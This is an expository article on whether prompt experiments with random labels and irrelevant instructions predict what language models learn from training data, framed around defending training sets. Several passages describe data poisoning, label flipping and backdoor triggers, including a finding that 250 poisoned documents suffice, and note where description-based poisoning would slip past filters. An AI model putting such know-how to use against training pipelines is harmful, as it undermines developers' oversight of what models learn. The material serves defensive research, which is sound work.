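# Instructions and Examples in Prompts as Guides to What Language Models Learn from Training Data

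## Telling and showing, in a prompt and in training data

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text currently in its input. To change the model's behavior, a user can add text to the prompt, which leaves the weights as they are, or a developer can train the model on more text, which changes them.

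Text added to a prompt or to training data can either tell the model about a behaviour or show it. Telling states the behaviour, as an instruction or as a description of how the model behaves. Showing gives examples of the behaviour without stating the rule.

Two findings cast doubt on how much the content of instructions and examples in a prompt matters. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that models do a task almost as well when the example answers in the prompt are random as when they are right. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) found that models learn a task just as fast with an irrelevant instruction as with a good one. These findings may not carry over to training data. Whether they do matters partly for security, because someone who slips text into a training set may be able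 to change what the trained model does.

### An assistant that answers in German

Suppose a company's assistant answers in English, and someone wants it to answer every question in German, whatever the language of the question. There are four ways to do this.

| | In the prompt | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | A line above the user's question: "Answer every question in German." | Articles, written in English, whose authors report that this assistant answers in German |
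| Showing | Five English questions, each with a German answer, and then the user's question | A thousand conversations in which a user asks in English and the assistant replies in German |

The names in the left-hand column come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It uses "in-context learning" for what happens when a model continues from an instruction, some examples or both in its input, with no change to its weights. The setting is "zero-shot" when the input contains only an instruction and "few-shot" when it includes examples, typically 10 to 100. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, contrast this with in-weights learning, where the model gets the information through training. For the right-hand column, Meinke and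 Evans (2023) use the terms "descriptions" and "demonstrations" in *Tell, Don't Show*. Many papers also call the examples in a prompt "demonstrations", so it is less confusing to keep "example" for prompts and "demonstration" for training data.

The table's categories can overlap, because a training item can also contain an instruction. If each of the thousand conversations opened with the line "Answer in German", the model might learn to use German only when that line is present, rather than always. Most of Webson and Pavlick's experiments combined instructions and training in this way, putting the instruction into every training item and updating the weights. Their GPT-3 runs relied on the prompt alone, as did their zero-shot tests, in which a model got the instruction without any training on the task.

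### What a prompt changes and what a gradient step changes

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $c$ for the instruction or examples, $x$ for the user's question and $y$ for the answer. A prompted model computes

$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x).$$

An instruction to answer in German doesn't change the model's weights. Attention layers let the computation at each position draw on all earlier positions, so the model can use the words "in German" as well as the question when it produces the first word of its answer. When the instruction is removed, the assistant goes back to English.

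Training works through a loss. For a document $d$ with tokens $d_1, d_2, \dots$ the usual loss is

$$L(\theta; d) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(d_t \mid d_1, \dots, d_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that in fact came next. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. One gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

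$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; d),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of mostly scraped text. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already gone through pretraining and continues on a much smaller set of chosen material, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of items by Brown and colleagues' account.

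After the training step, the model answers from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$. The document $d$ is no longer part of the input, so it can affect the answer only through the change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.

That is a bigger obstacle for telling than for showing. In a demonstration, the tokens to predict are the German words, so each training step directly raises the probability of a German reply to an English question. In a description, the tokens to predict are English words, such as "the assistant answers in German", and a step on that sentence makes the model better at producing the sentence. Nothing in the loss rewards replying in German. The model will learn to do so from the description only if the weight changes that help it predict the sentence also affect how it replies.

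Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested almost exactly this case. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They then asked it questions using prompts that contained no instructions and didn't mention German. Answering correctly requires what they call out-of-context reasoning. Standard fine-tuning on the descriptions failed, but it worked once they added 300 paraphrases of each description, at least when the prompt gave the chatbot's name. Whether a description in the training data affects behaviour can therefore depend on how many different wordings of it the data contains.

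A real experiment also illustrates showing in training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the replies in German. The models then also used German to answer quite different questions.

### Labels, poisoning and backdoors

Both prompt findings, and the terms used to describe them, come mainly from tasks with a short list of permitted answers. A label is the answer that goes with an input, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The label space is the set of answers the task allows, here those two words. If an experimenter picks labels at random from this label space, about half will be right by chance, and together they will still show what the possible answers are. The German case has no such list, but a reply in fluent German that gets the facts wrong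 is the counterpart to a wrong label.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. If the adversary can alter only the labels, the attack is called "label flipping". A backdoor attack makes the trained model behave as the adversary chose, but only on inputs that contain a particular pattern, the trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger.

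The exposure comes from how developers collect data. They scrape text from a very wide range of public sources, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change their content. Data for later training stages often comes from many human contributors, any of whom could be hostile.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor similar to the invented case, with a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. In the paper's largest experiments, the trigger instead made the model produce gibberish. For that backdoor, 250 poisoned documents were enough in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.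 With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data, so nobody will find them by reading. A defender needs rules about which kinds of text to inspect and which to let through, and those rules depend on beliefs about what models learn from each kind.

### Four inferences from prompts to training

Someone who knew only the prompt findings might reach such beliefs by one of four inferences. Here, a feature is "idle" if changing it does not affect behaviour.

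1. The meaning of instructions is idle in a prompt, so descriptions in training data are idle.
2. The correctness of answers is idle in a prompt, so wrong demonstrations in training data teach only the format.
3. What a text does in a prompt predicts what it does in training.
4. Whichever of telling and showing is stronger in a prompt is stronger in training.

The general principle is that a text's effect in a prompt predicts its effect in training. The claim about descriptions follows from this principle and the irrelevant-instruction finding, and the claim about wrong demonstrations follows from the principle and the random-label finding. The claim about relative strength requires more than the weak form of the principle, because even if each text pushes the model in the same direction in a prompt and in training, telling could have a stronger effect than showing in one and a weaker effect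 in the other.

Filtering training data only for records of bad behaviour assumes that descriptions of AI systems don't affect what a model learns. In the German case, such a filter would look for German replies and let through English articles about the assistant's habit. If such articles do teach the model that habit, the filter has missed the entire attack. The assumption is already doubtful. A current assistant will answer in French if "German" is changed to "French" in the instruction, so the irrelevant-instruction finding cannot mean that models never use the content of an instruction.

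Direct evidence also shows that descriptions in training can matter. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about the constitution of its model Claude (the company's statement of how Claude should act and why) improved the model's behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in one specially marked context, and then on risky advice placed in that context. On questions outside the context and unlike the advice, 17% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model trained without the documents. This is weaker evidence for telling than it looks, because most of the documents included transcripts of the misbehaviour along with commentary, and the result did not hold reliably in a smaller and a larger model.

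A description in training data may also have an effect that appears only in later training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) first trained one group of models on statements about named chatbots, including one that favours words beginning with a vowel. When later trained towards that style, a model from this group got as far in four rounds as a model without the first training did in seven. A defender who tests a model right after training it on descriptions could therefore see very little change, yet the model could pick up the bad behaviour faster from the next batch of data.

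Min and colleagues found their result about wrong answers in prompts counter-intuitive because correct pairs of input and label are critical in ordinary supervised training. Concluding from it that wrong answers are harmless in training treats a contrast between prompts and training as a similarity. The two differ because a model that can already classify film reviews may need the examples in a prompt only to identify the task, whereas in training every wrong answer is a target that the gradient step makes more likely. If the thousand German conversations included wrong drug doses, this inference would imply that an assistant trained on them will speak German and be as accurate about medicine as before. A defender who believed that would check the form of fine-tuning data but not the answers, leaving the model open to label flipping.

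Inference 3 matters because it would let a defender screen a suspicious document by pasting it into a prompt and observing the model's behavior, instead of paying for a training run. If prompts are a poor guide, documents that look harmless in this test will go into the training set and do damage there. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives the best theoretical argument for the shortcut. It shows that running a model with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small, low-rank change to the weights of one kind of layer. A prompt therefore amounts to a kind of weight change. But the defender needs gradient descent on the same text to produce the same change, and the equivalence doesn't guarantee that.

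Chan and colleagues found that models can generalize differently from examples in the context than from examples in training data. They gave small transformers artificial items with two features, only one of which determined the label, and then tested them on a new combination of features. The models followed the one-feature rule when the items were in the training data, but when the items were in the context, they went by overall similarity and split evenly between the two candidate labels. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule in context, while one with a billion did not, so the gap may shrink with scale and training on natural text. The study did not test how large language models generalize from such items when they learn them in training.

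The last inference would tell a defender how to divide reviewing time between descriptions and demonstrations, but the ranking of the two is not fixed even in prompts. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures a description by the number of extra examples that would reduce the error as much. The task is linear regression, in which the model must infer a hidden list of numbers, and the description is a guess at that list. With five numbers to infer, a very specific and fully reliable description is worth about 106 examples to an ideal Bayesian predictor. If the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, its value before any examples are given falls to 4.7. Pretrained language models made far less use of highly specific descriptions than the ideal predictor when they answered immediately. Most came close to it when they could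 reason first, but a gradient step on a document includes no such reasoning.

In training, descriptions may well be more effective than demonstrations. Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient and that richer descriptions of Claude's character were among its best interventions. The comparison is only suggestive, because regression problems have very little in common with an assistant's character. Still, if a defender had seen models neglect detailed descriptions in prompts and therefore assigned all the reviewers to demonstrations, the more effective material would have gone unchecked.

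## Prompt experiments with randomized and reversed labels

Random labels in a prompt sometimes do little harm, depending on the task, the model, the number of examples and how the experimenter scores the answers.

### What the random-label experiment measured

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), and obtained predictions from each in two ways. In the direct method, the prompt contains $k$ examples and a new input $x$, and the prediction is the label in the label space $C$ with the highest probability:

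$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x).$$

In the channel method, inputs and labels swap places, and the prediction is the label that makes the new input most probable:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; p_\theta(x \mid y_1, x_1, \dots, y_k, x_k, y).$$

The paper counts each pairing of a model with a method as a separate model, which is how it arrives at 12.

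The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 10 multiple-choice tasks. The experiment compared prompts with no examples, prompts with correctly labelled examples, and prompts with examples labelled at random from the set of possible labels. Prompts with examples normally contained 16. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Correct examples usually gave a clear improvement over no examples, and most of that improvement remained when the labels were random.

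Some of the performance loss came from uniformly random labels misrepresenting how common each label is, rather than from inputs being paired with wrong labels. When the random labels followed the true frequencies instead, the loss for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) with the channel method shrank from 5.0 points to 3.5.

If the pairing of inputs with labels contributes so little, something else in the examples must be helping. Min and colleagues therefore removed other features from the random-label examples.

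| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Sentences from an unrelated news corpus replace the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of the four combinations of model and method |
| Random English words replace the labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Only the inputs remain, or only the labels | About the same as with no examples, or worse |

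The label space probably affects the two methods differently because only the direct method requires the model to produce a label. Pairing inputs with labels can by itself preserve a surprising amount of the improvement from examples. With the direct method, a model called MetaICL kept 95% of its improvement in classification when the examples were random news sentences with random labels. It did significantly worse when the prompt listed only the labels.

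MetaICL is GPT-2 Large further trained on many supervised datasets, each formatted as prompts with examples. Random labels in the prompt lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that this training teaches a model to rely on the easiest parts of a prompt to use, such as the format, and to neglect how inputs are paired with labels. MetaICL is a single small model, so it is weak evidence about this kind of training in general.

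The averages also include models whose scores had little room to fall. With the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a model with 6.7 billion parameters did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. At the other extreme, GPT-J's score fell by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

### Half of the random labels are right

A label drawn uniformly from $C$ possible labels is correct with probability $1/C$. In a two-label task with 16 examples, an average of 8 random labels are correct, and about four in five prompts have between 6 and 10 correct labels. With four possible labels, the average is 4 of the 16.

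When there are two possible labels, eight right labels and eight wrong ones give, on average, no evidence about which inputs go with which label. They don't give evidence for a different task either, so a model that already knows how to classify film reviews can carry on as before. Random labels therefore test whether a model needs the examples to supply the link between inputs and labels, but not whether it would adopt a different link if the examples consistently showed one.

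When an experimenter randomizes only a fraction $r$ of the labels, the expected fraction of wrong labels is

$$w = r\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

With two labels, this is half of $r$, so right labels outnumber wrong ones, on average, until the experimenter has randomized every label.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) gradually randomized the labels in prompts for LLaMa-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. Accuracy stayed roughly constant until they had randomized 60% of the labels. At that point only about 30% of the labels were wrong, because about half of the random labels were correct by chance. In a prompt with 140 examples, the most they used for this dataset, about 98 labels would still be right. A model that learned the task entirely from the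 labels could do well on such a prompt, so the flat accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned from the labels or ignored them.

The log likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, was more informative. It already fell when Kossen and colleagues randomized 20% of the labels, which made about 10% of them wrong. If a model's probability for the correct label drops from 0.95 to 0.60, its answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log likelihood falls from −0.05 to −0.51. When every label was random and the prompt was at its full length, accuracy also fell, by 34.8 points for LLaMa-2-70B on SST-2.

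Random labels are sometimes correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. In a two-label task, this is the same as reversing the labels. In classification, MetaICL kept 92% of its improvement from examples, while GPT-J's score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples. In multiple choice, MetaICL kept all of its improvement and GPT-J kept 97%.

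These results are better evidence of indifference than the random-label results, at least for classification. In multiple choice, though, a wrong answer to one question usually implies nothing about the next. If an example gives the answer that feet create valleys, the model has no new rule to apply to a question about sunlight, except perhaps to choose wrong answers.

### How much a correct label is worth

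*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaced the comparison of averages with a slope. If $s$ is the percentage of example labels that are correct and $y$ is the accuracy, the fitted line is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

where $\beta_1$ measures sensitivity to labels. Across 17 classification datasets, the slope was about 0.31. On a two-label task, a slope of this size implies a loss of about 15 points from random labels and about 31 from reversed ones. The slope reached 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy could differ by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On a few datasets the slope was slightly negative.

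A second measure is the share of the benefit from examples that depends on correct labels. It is calculated by dividing the accuracy lost when labels are randomized by the accuracy gained from using correctly labeled examples instead of none. If accuracy is 60% with no examples, 80% with correct labels and 75% with random labels, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. The five-point loss is minor here, but it would be nearly the whole benefit if correctly labeled examples had added only six points.

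Much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from seemingly small experimental choices. Yoo and colleagues found a much larger effect when they used the direct method, accuracy and all 17 datasets instead of the channel method, a different score and five datasets. The channel method and more detailed task descriptions both lowered sensitivity to wrong labels, while adding examples raised it. Where the slope was below 0.1, the model was mostly struggling to do the task at all, so it seemed robust to wrong labels only because it had failed to learn from correct ones.

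Wrong labels in an unbalanced dataset also change how often each label appears, which could confound the results. Yoo and colleagues checked this by balancing the labels in the examples for several such datasets. The average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, so the shift in frequencies can't explain the whole effect.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

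*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways that examples can help a model. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it can already do. In task learning, it picks up a link between inputs and labels that was not in its pretraining data. Examples with random labels can help only through task recognition. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols removes the hint in the words, so the model has to learn the link from the examples.

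In experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, the models performed fairly well through recognition alone, but recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both. The result for recognition fits Min and colleagues' finding that scores rose little after eight examples, whether the labels were right or random. Models that use the examples only to identify the task would show that pattern, because a few examples are enough to identify it.

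Recognition also depends on the task. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that models could recognize sentiment classification even when no example resembled the new input, and attributed differences between datasets to the tasks themselves. The balance between recognition and learning also depends on more than model size. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

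Kossen and colleagues built a task from 109 private messages between two of the paper's authors, asking models which of the two had written each message. A model might know from pretraining what authorship identification is, but it could not know these two people's writing habits. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and larger LLaMa-2 models did better than smaller ones. Models can therefore learn from labels in a prompt, and the random-label result shows only that they often don't need to.

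### Reversed labels and larger models

Reversed labels help distinguish recognizing a familiar task from learning a new one from the examples. In sentiment classification, the words "positive" and "negative" suggest the usual task, but the examples consistently swap them. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on six two-label datasets with 16 examples per label. It scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%.

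OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Flipping every answer would have lowered its score to 9.7%, so its actual drop was about 84% of the drop from a complete reversal. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, so Wei and colleagues grouped even the 175-billion-parameter version with the "small" models. The number of parameters is evidently not the only factor. The reversed examples still affected the models that scored near 50%, because they destroyed the models' performance without teaching them the opposite rule.

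Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning a new link between inputs and labels when the label words were neutral, but worse when the words already had a meaning. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, it raised the smallest model's accuracy by 9.6 points. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while that of the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though that training included none.

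Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore reversed labels. They used longer prompts and counted an answer as correct if it followed the reversed labels. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, LLaMa-2-7B did no worse with up to 79 reversed examples than with normal ones. On SST-2, reversing the labels lowered its accuracy by 34 points, while LLaMa-2-70B came within 2 points of its normal accuracy. Having too few examples may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of model size, though the two papers also used different models.

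The results also count against the claim that large models can fully override what they learned in pretraining. Even where accuracy nearly recovered, the models were less confident in their answers with reversed labels than with the original ones, and this gap levelled off as the prompt grew. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped when there were few examples, but not when there were many.

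### A zero that follows from the definition

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluded that prompts cannot make small models adopt reversed labels. He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples, and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every case.

The zero is not evidence for that conclusion. Write $y^*$ for the true label, $\phi(y^*)$ for the reversed label and $f$ for the model's answer. The paper defines the override rate as

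$$P\big(f = y^* \;\text{ and }\; f = \phi(y^*)\big).$$

The reversal changes every label, so $\phi(y^*)$ never equals $y^*$, and no answer can equal both. The rate would be zero whether a model followed the reversed examples perfectly or answered at random. The related claim that models follow the prompt only by losing accuracy is also true by definition in a two-label task, because every answer that matches the reversed label is incorrect under the true label.

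The paper's introduction describes a more useful measure, the share of answers that are correct under the reversed rule. With eight reversed examples on SST-2, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.6%. The same model had 92.5% accuracy with eight correct examples, so the labels clearly affected it, although 52.6% could be little more than guessing. The version without instruction tuning followed the reversed labels 62.6% of the time, and Gemma-3-4B did so only 18.4% of the time.

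Read this way, Krishna Kumar's data support the weaker claim that eight reversed examples often disrupt a small model and sometimes push its accuracy below chance, but don't make it reverse its answers consistently. This is compatible with Kossen and colleagues' results from much longer prompts and with Wei and colleagues' finding about instruction tuning. However, Krishna Kumar wrongly says that GPT-3 flipped its answers in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

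### When every example has the same label

A prompt can also mislead a model when all its labels are the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had one label, such as "cat", and then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight.

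The collapse is consistent with the random-label result. In a two-label task with 16 examples, random draws give every example the same label about once in 33,000 prompts, so Min and colleagues' experiment would almost never have included such a case. The collapse is also consistent with models learning from the examples, since "always answer cat" fits all eight and a model that learned from the labels might well adopt that rule.

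Liu's more surprising result came from examples labeled with five different nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. This extends Min and colleagues' finding about the label space, but "complete" seems too strong. In a test with four animals, Liu left "dog" out of the example labels, and two of the three models still gave it probabilities of 0.35 and 0.41 when it was the right answer.

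The same four-way test contains a counterexample to the claim that random labels barely hurt. With random labels, Llama-3.2-1B fell only from 78% to 73%, but Pythia-1B fell from 78% to 46% and Qwen3-8B from 92% to 45%. With four possible labels, only about two of the eight examples would be labeled correctly by chance. The position of the examples also mattered. In the two-label task, one correct example completely reversed the collapse when it came last but had no effect when it came first. An experiment that varies only the number of wrong labels can miss this effect of position.

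### Where models are indifferent to labels

The claim that correct example labels matter little is most credible for familiar tasks, short prompts and scores that count only the final answer. The label words must also name categories the model has already learned, so that a few examples can identify the task. The claim is also credible for many multiple-choice tasks, because one answer reveals little about the next. For hate speech, private messages and arbitrary symbols, the evidence suggests that correct labels do matter. Even sentiment classification, a very familiar task, became highly sensitive to the labels in long prompts.

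The evidence on model size is mixed below about 20 billion parameters and clearer above. Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity generally rose with size up to 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, even for GPT-3. But Kossen and colleagues found that random labels lowered the log likelihood of their most capable model, LLaMa-2-70B, on all nine of their tasks. Small models sometimes showed no drop, but on the harder tasks they were often guessing even with correct labels. None of these experiments used a model close to today's leading assistants. Greater size and longer prompts should make such models more responsive to labels, but instruction tuning could make them less likely to reverse familiar ones, so the net effect is hard to predict.

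Free-text replies differ even more from the original experiment. Min and colleagues did not test them because a random reply to an open question is almost never right by chance and also changes what the replies look like. They cite related work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on examples that include worked reasoning. Using reasoning from a different example hurt performance significantly, while wrong equations hurt it less than expected. A German reply with a wrong drug dose is perhaps closer to the wrong equations, because the language and format are right and only a detail is false. If so, a model might copy the German from the prompt and still give the correct dose from what it learned in pretraining.

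## Experiments with irrelevant and misleading instructions

In the second well-known prompt experiment, Webson and Pavlick kept the labels correct and changed the instruction. They used textual entailment, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. For instance, the premise that nobody has found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq does not entail the hypothesis that somebody has.

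### Five kinds of template

A template is fixed text that goes around the premise and the hypothesis, with a slot for the answer, which here is "yes" or "no". Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates in five categories.

| Category | What the template adds |
|---|---|
| Instructive | A question about entailment, such as whether the premise justifies the hypothesis |
| Moderately misleading | A question about a related task, such as whether the hypothesis is a paraphrase |
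| Extremely misleading | A question about an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news |
| Irrelevant | A sentence about no task, such as "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong" |
| Null | Nothing |

The eight models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3. Three were versions of T0, which had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. T0's training did not include entailment. The smaller models received between 0 and 256 labelled items, and the largest received 16.

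When given labelled items, every model did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The effect of misleading templates varied by model. ALBERT did significantly worse with moderately misleading templates, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did worse with extremely misleading ones, and GPT-3 did about equally well with both kinds and with instructive templates.

Most models did far worse with null templates than with irrelevant ones, so even an unrelated sentence about fish stock evidently helps. Part of the explanation may be the format, because the bonito template puts the hypothesis in quotation marks and follows it with a question mark, which makes it look like a yes-or-no question. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect in irrelevant templates, while instructive templates seemed to suppress that effect.

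The answer words mattered much more than the template. With 32 labelled items and a good instruction, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points higher when "yes" stood for entailment than when "no" did. The smaller T0 learned substantially faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" than from a good instruction with "cat" for entailment and "dog" for its absence. With such arbitrary words, models often struggled to reach a median of 60% even after 64 items. So the models were sensitive to the meaning of some input words, but mainly those they had to produce.

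### Most of these models were in training

People usually cite this as a result about prompting, but only the GPT-3 runs and the tests with no labelled examples left the model's weights unchanged. In the other experiments, the models were trained on a few labelled examples and could go over them many times.

Webson and Pavlick's summary of significant differences covers 11 combinations of a model and a number of items. Seven of these involved weight updates, and instructive templates did not significantly outperform irrelevant ones in any of the seven. The finding is therefore partly about in-weights learning. A model can still learn the task from correct answers when every training item contains an irrelevant sentence.

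The loss explains why. For a template $i$, an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, training lowers

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid i, x).$$

The template is the same in every item, so only the premise and the hypothesis can help the model predict which items have the answer "yes". A good instruction could still give the model a head start, but this was too small to measure once the model had seen a handful of correct answers.

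This result gives little support to the inference that descriptions in training data have no effect. The model was not trained to predict the template, which was only part of the input and always came with a correct answer. The descriptions of Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, came with no examples of its German replies, so the model could only have learned the habit from the descriptions. Experiments that remove the content of task definitions used in instruction tuning come closer to testing what such text contributes, but they also keep the answers.

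### One wrong instruction against many correct examples

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a theoretical account of how correct examples in a prompt can outweigh a bad instruction. They treat the model as inferring which task $t$, out of those it met in pretraining, produced the prompt. Let $t^*$ be the intended task, $\pi$ the prior probability of a task and $i$ the instruction. Leaving out a term for the new question, which does not grow with the number of examples, the log odds of a wrong task $t$ after $N$ examples are

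$$\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi(t^*)} + \log\frac{p(i \mid t)}{p(i \mid t^*)} + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x_n, y_n \mid t)}{p(x_n, y_n \mid t^*)}.$$

The instruction contributes one term, however many examples follow. An irrelevant instruction is about equally likely under every task, so its term is close to zero. A misleading instruction contributes a term that favours the wrong task, but each informative example favours the right one.

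Suppose the two tasks are equally likely before the prompt, a misleading instruction favours the wrong one by 1,000 to 1, and each example favours the right one by 4 to 1. With no examples, the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the wrong task, so the instruction decides the answer. Five examples are enough to cancel it, because $4^5$ is 1,024. After ten, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 for the right task, and the instruction does little harm.

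Webson and Pavlick's exceptions fit this account quite well. Instructive templates beat irrelevant ones in only two of the 11 combinations, the two larger versions of T0 with no labelled items, where the template was the only guide to the task. The fit isn't perfect, because the largest version, T0++, still scored 78% with no labelled items when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, and it did no better with one of the good instructions. If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. T0++ seems to have treated a pair of sentences as an entailment problem by default.

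The examples also have to rule out other possible tasks. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the task could be to name the capital or the largest city, and adding more countries whose capital is also their largest city won't show which. Tong and colleagues tested this with prompts that pair countries with sports. With eight examples, Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 60% when the sports fit only one rule and 20% when they fit several.

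Wrong instructions that differ from example to example are harder to overcome, because each one adds its own term to the sum. An example with 4-to-1 evidence for the right task still helps a little if its instruction favours the wrong task by 3 to 1, but makes things worse if the instruction favours it by 5 to 1. Tong and colleagues looked for this difference by giving Qwen3-235B between 1 and 50 addition problems with correct sums but the wrong operator sign. The probability of the correct digits stabilised as examples accumulated when the sign was always ×, but kept fluctuating even after many examples when the sign varied. They used a single fixed question, so this is more an illustration than a test.

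The theory also can't predict how many examples a model will need when the instruction never accompanied the intended task in pretraining. In that case $p(i \mid t^*)$ is zero, and by the ordinary formula no number of examples could lead the model to infer the task. Tong and colleagues assume that the model extends the instruction term to some finite value instead, which is plausible for a neural network, but the pretraining data don't determine that value.

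### People given the same instructions

Webson and Pavlick took the result as evidence that models do not understand instructions the way people do, because they assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found it wrong.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, collected 597 responses and discarded those from participants who had answered too fast. Only the first item each person saw counted towards the main result, and nobody received feedback. People given irrelevant instructions mostly did the entailment task anyway, and did it well. With a template containing a complaint about inflections in Middle English, they scored 79%. T0++ and another instruction-tuned model, Flan-T5, scored 83%, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored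 67%. A sensible reader who gets two sentences, a remark about grammar and a choice between "yes" and "no" will guess the intended question, so ignoring an irrelevant instruction is poor evidence that a reader cannot understand instructions.

People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues picked items for which the stated task and entailment have opposite answers. People did the stated task, while T0++, Flan-T5 and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment instead. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its results varied a lot between templates. For example, when the template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 always judged entailment, which people never did.

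A small pilot with students suggests that people also drop a misleading instruction once correct answers contradict it. Two students were given an instruction that asked about paraphrases. The one who received no feedback judged paraphrases, while the one who saw the correct entailment answer after each item soon switched to entailment. An instruction about grammar was harder to overcome. One student who received feedback worked out the real task, but another never did. The pilot had too few students to show how common each reaction is, but the first two behaved much as the theory would predict.

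Entailment may be an unusually easy task to guess from the input. Neither a person nor a model could infer from an irrelevant remark about fish stock that they should answer an English question in German, because the input does not suggest that task.

### Newer models mostly follow the meaning, if they are large enough

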